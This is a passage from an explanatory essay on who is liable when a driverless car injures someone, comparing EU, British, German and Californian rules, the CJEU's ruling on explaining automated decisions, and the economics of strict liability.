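How much of this helps Marta depends on where and when the taxi entered service. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and five countries, including Spain, had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

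A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, she still has to rely on the old law, though judges should interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national versions also differ. The German law lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as the supplier of a network, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In trade-secret disputes, a court may appoint an independent expert, and the other side sees the material only through its lawyers. Source code and training data can then reach the court without going straight to a competitor. The Finnish and Swedish drafts require a claimant to face difficulty, but not "excessive" difficulty, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This would help people like Marta, but Reed Smith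 doubts that the directive allows it. Finland also excludes the development-risk defence.

Cars that entered service before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules. A software update can bring such a car under the new rules if it is a *substantial modification*. Roughly, this means that the update changes the car's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and either makes the car more dangerous or creates a new kind of hazard. If a company replaced a car's modular software with an end-to-end network in 2027, lawyers could reasonably dispute whether the car had become a new product.

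The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. It withdrew the proposal that October. Marta loses little, because the Product Liability Directive covers physical injury. The withdrawal matters more to someone who wants to sue a fleet operator that did not make the car, or who suffered algorithmic discrimination. That person depends on national law and may have to prove carelessness without the proposed presumptions.

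The UK is no longer bound by EU directives, although Northern Ireland must adopt this one under its post-Brexit arrangements. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that the rest of the country should also treat software and AI as products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

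### Naming someone before the crash

Even with the presumptions, Marta has to argue about whether the car was defective. A law can avoid much of this argument by specifying in advance who is liable for harm the car causes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how a car drives before the government may authorise the car to drive itself. The company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of meeting its obligations. Some cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, she commits no offence if it speeds or drives dangerously. She loses this immunity if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. If a car can make a whole journey without such a person, a licensed operator must oversee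 it.

The immunity would not have helped Vasquez in Tempe or McGee in Key Largo. The Act authorises only cars that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them, and both cars relied on a person to watch the road. This limit is sensible because it makes a company that wants to call its car self-driving accept responsibility for the driving, instead of keeping a human in the seat to take the blame.

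If an authorised car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the problem or suspend the authorisation. The Act reserves criminal penalties mainly for companies and managers who withhold safety information or give false information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. A prosecutor has to prove what the company knew and what it told the regulator. Evidence of this can come from emails and test reports, but not from the network's weights.

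A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. When an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to have the full 2024 scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if neither the keeper nor the driver did anything wrong. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle at their own expense. There are only a few exceptions, such as force majeure. For automated driving, the Act limits compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit.

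In September 2026, a law extending this liability to electric scooters cleared the upper house of parliament. The government argued that victims often could not identify the rider or prove fault, especially with rented scooters, according to Sozialticker's *Neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (2026). Driverless taxis pose a similar problem because there is no driver to identify, and the victim likewise claims from the company that runs the fleet.

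In Germany, Marta would therefore have little reason to prove a defect, because she could claim from the taxi's keeper, whose insurer would pay. The insurer could then bring her claim under the Product Liability Directive, which allows this for anyone who has taken over the victim's rights. If the keeper and the manufacturer are different companies, their insurers may argue about the network long after Marta has been paid. The insurers can more easily pay for experts than she can.

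German law also requires a *technical supervisor* for cars that drive without anyone on board. This person can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The keeper must insure the supervisor against claims. The role resembles that of the Waymo worker in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the school bus, and it carries the danger Elish described. If a supervisor looking after 20 cars approves a bad manoeuvre on the basis of one unclear image, prosecutors may find it easier to charge the supervisor than the managers who set that workload.

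California has a simpler rule for traffic violations. Police usually ticket the driver, but a driverless car has none, so since July 2026 Assembly Bill 1777 has let them issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer instead. The notice carries no fixed fine, but it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. An officer who sees a car run a red light can issue a notice without knowing why the car did so. A company that had received 30 notices about the same junction would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen a crash there.

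The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Congress has been considering, would require companies to prepare a *safety case*, a documented argument that a car is safe enough. It would stop states from setting their own performance standards for automated cars but leave claims for damages to the courts. Under existing federal law, a company can meet a federal safety standard and still be liable at common law, so American juries would continue to decide cases like Key Largo. The safety case might become important evidence in them. It would show that the company knew about any risk it discussed, such as cyclists at dusk, and a jury might want to know why a risk was left out.

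### Does a formula count as an explanation?

None of these laws guarantees that Marta will learn why the car hit her. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, which began with a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, an administrative court in Vienna thought the customer was entitled to information including the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score.

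The EU court held that the customer may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a failure to explain it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

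If the company claims that its method is a trade secret, it doesn't have to give the customer everything, but it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the customer's right against the company's interest in secrecy.

A table of weights is a formula in this sense, so handing it over would not be enough. The court's suggestion of showing how different data would change the result is much easier to apply to a network. Without knowing what any unit represents, a lender can enter a higher income, run the network again and report that the applicant would have been accepted with €200 more a month. Investigators use the same method when they replay a crash with one thing changed.

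But a company that used a driving vision-language-action model could not meet the "actually applied" requirement just by printing the model's own explanation, even if it sounded reasonable. The company would first have to show that the explanation had influenced the driving path.

The method is also biased, because it varies the data about the person and so shows what would have had to be different about her. Marta might learn that the car would have stopped if her coat had been lighter. It might also have stopped if the company had trained the network on more cyclists at dusk, but the company could leave this out because it is not a fact about Marta. Both statements would be true, yet the first makes the crash look like her fault. She would need an explanation that included the second to challenge the company's conduct.

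It's doubtful that the right applies to Marta. It covers decisions that are made solely by automated means, use a person's personal data, and have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. She could argue that the camera images of her are personal data and that a broken hip is serious enough. The company could reply that its car detected a cyclist and made no decision about Marta as an identifiable person. The judgment concerned credit ratings and doesn't settle this question. For now, it's more useful as a standard for a good explanation than as a way for crash victims to get one.

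### Are safer cars at a disadvantage?

Manufacturers complain that strict liability makes them pay for the injuries their cars cause but gives them no credit for the injuries their cars prevent. This could keep a car off the road even if it would save lives, depending on how much human drivers have to pay for the injuries they cause.

Suppose human taxi drivers seriously injure ten cyclists in every 100 million kilometres, a driverless fleet injures two, and each injury costs €500,000. If both are strictly liable and pay for every injury, the safer fleet is cheaper to insure, at 1 cent per kilometre against 5 cents for the human drivers. But if the fleet still pays for every injury while victims of human drivers must prove carelessness, and only one in ten succeeds, the human drivers' insurance falls to half a cent per kilometre, half the cost of the fleet's.

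The disadvantage therefore comes from treating the two kinds of driver differently. German keeper liability largely avoids this, since it applies to a taxi whether or not someone is driving it. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products, but it makes manufacturers liable only for injuries caused by a defect. Clearer rules may encourage companies to adopt AI, as the preamble says they will, but companies still face plenty of uncertainty because national laws differ and it isn't settled how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a driverless car.

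*The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by Jones Day, a law firm that advises manufacturers, warns that the presumptions may significantly erode the rule that claimants must prove their case. This is true, and the EU intended some of it. According to the preamble, manufacturers know far more than the people they injure, who would often lose valid claims without help. A manufacturer can rerun the network, test it and call the engineers who trained it. If even the manufacturer can't find out why the car turned, it seems fairer for the manufacturer to bear the loss than for Marta to, since it chose to put the network on the road.

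This gives companies a mixed incentive to build cars that they can explain. A detailed log like the one from Tempe could help a company rebut a presumption by showing that its car had reacted correctly, but it could also help the victim by showing that the software had discarded an object's past positions. A company that expects its logs to be damaging may prefer to keep fewer of them, unless the law requires them and treats a missing log as a sign of a defect.

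### Compensation without an answer

Strict liability can also end a case before anyone discovers what went wrong. If the company offers Marta a generous sum and she accepts, the court orders no disclosure and no expert replays the recording. Uber settled the Tempe case, and the public learned about the software from the NTSB. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but a settlement leaves no judgment to publish.

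An injured person who can't work may value money soon more than an explanation in six years, and she is free to refuse the offer. A payment without a finding of fault doesn't establish that nobody was at fault. The directive leaves other claims under national law untouched, and prosecutors can still investigate. But perhaps no one will have a strong reason to look for fault once the victim has been paid and the insurer has closed the file. The company would rather not know, or at least not have a written record.

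Legislators can give this task to someone who can act whether or not the victim makes a claim. The British Act of 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated cars. They aim to find out what happened and reduce the risk of it happening again, not to establish blame or liability. They can legally obtain evidence from companies, so they could examine the recording and have the network replayed even if the insurer had already paid and the family had never gone to court.
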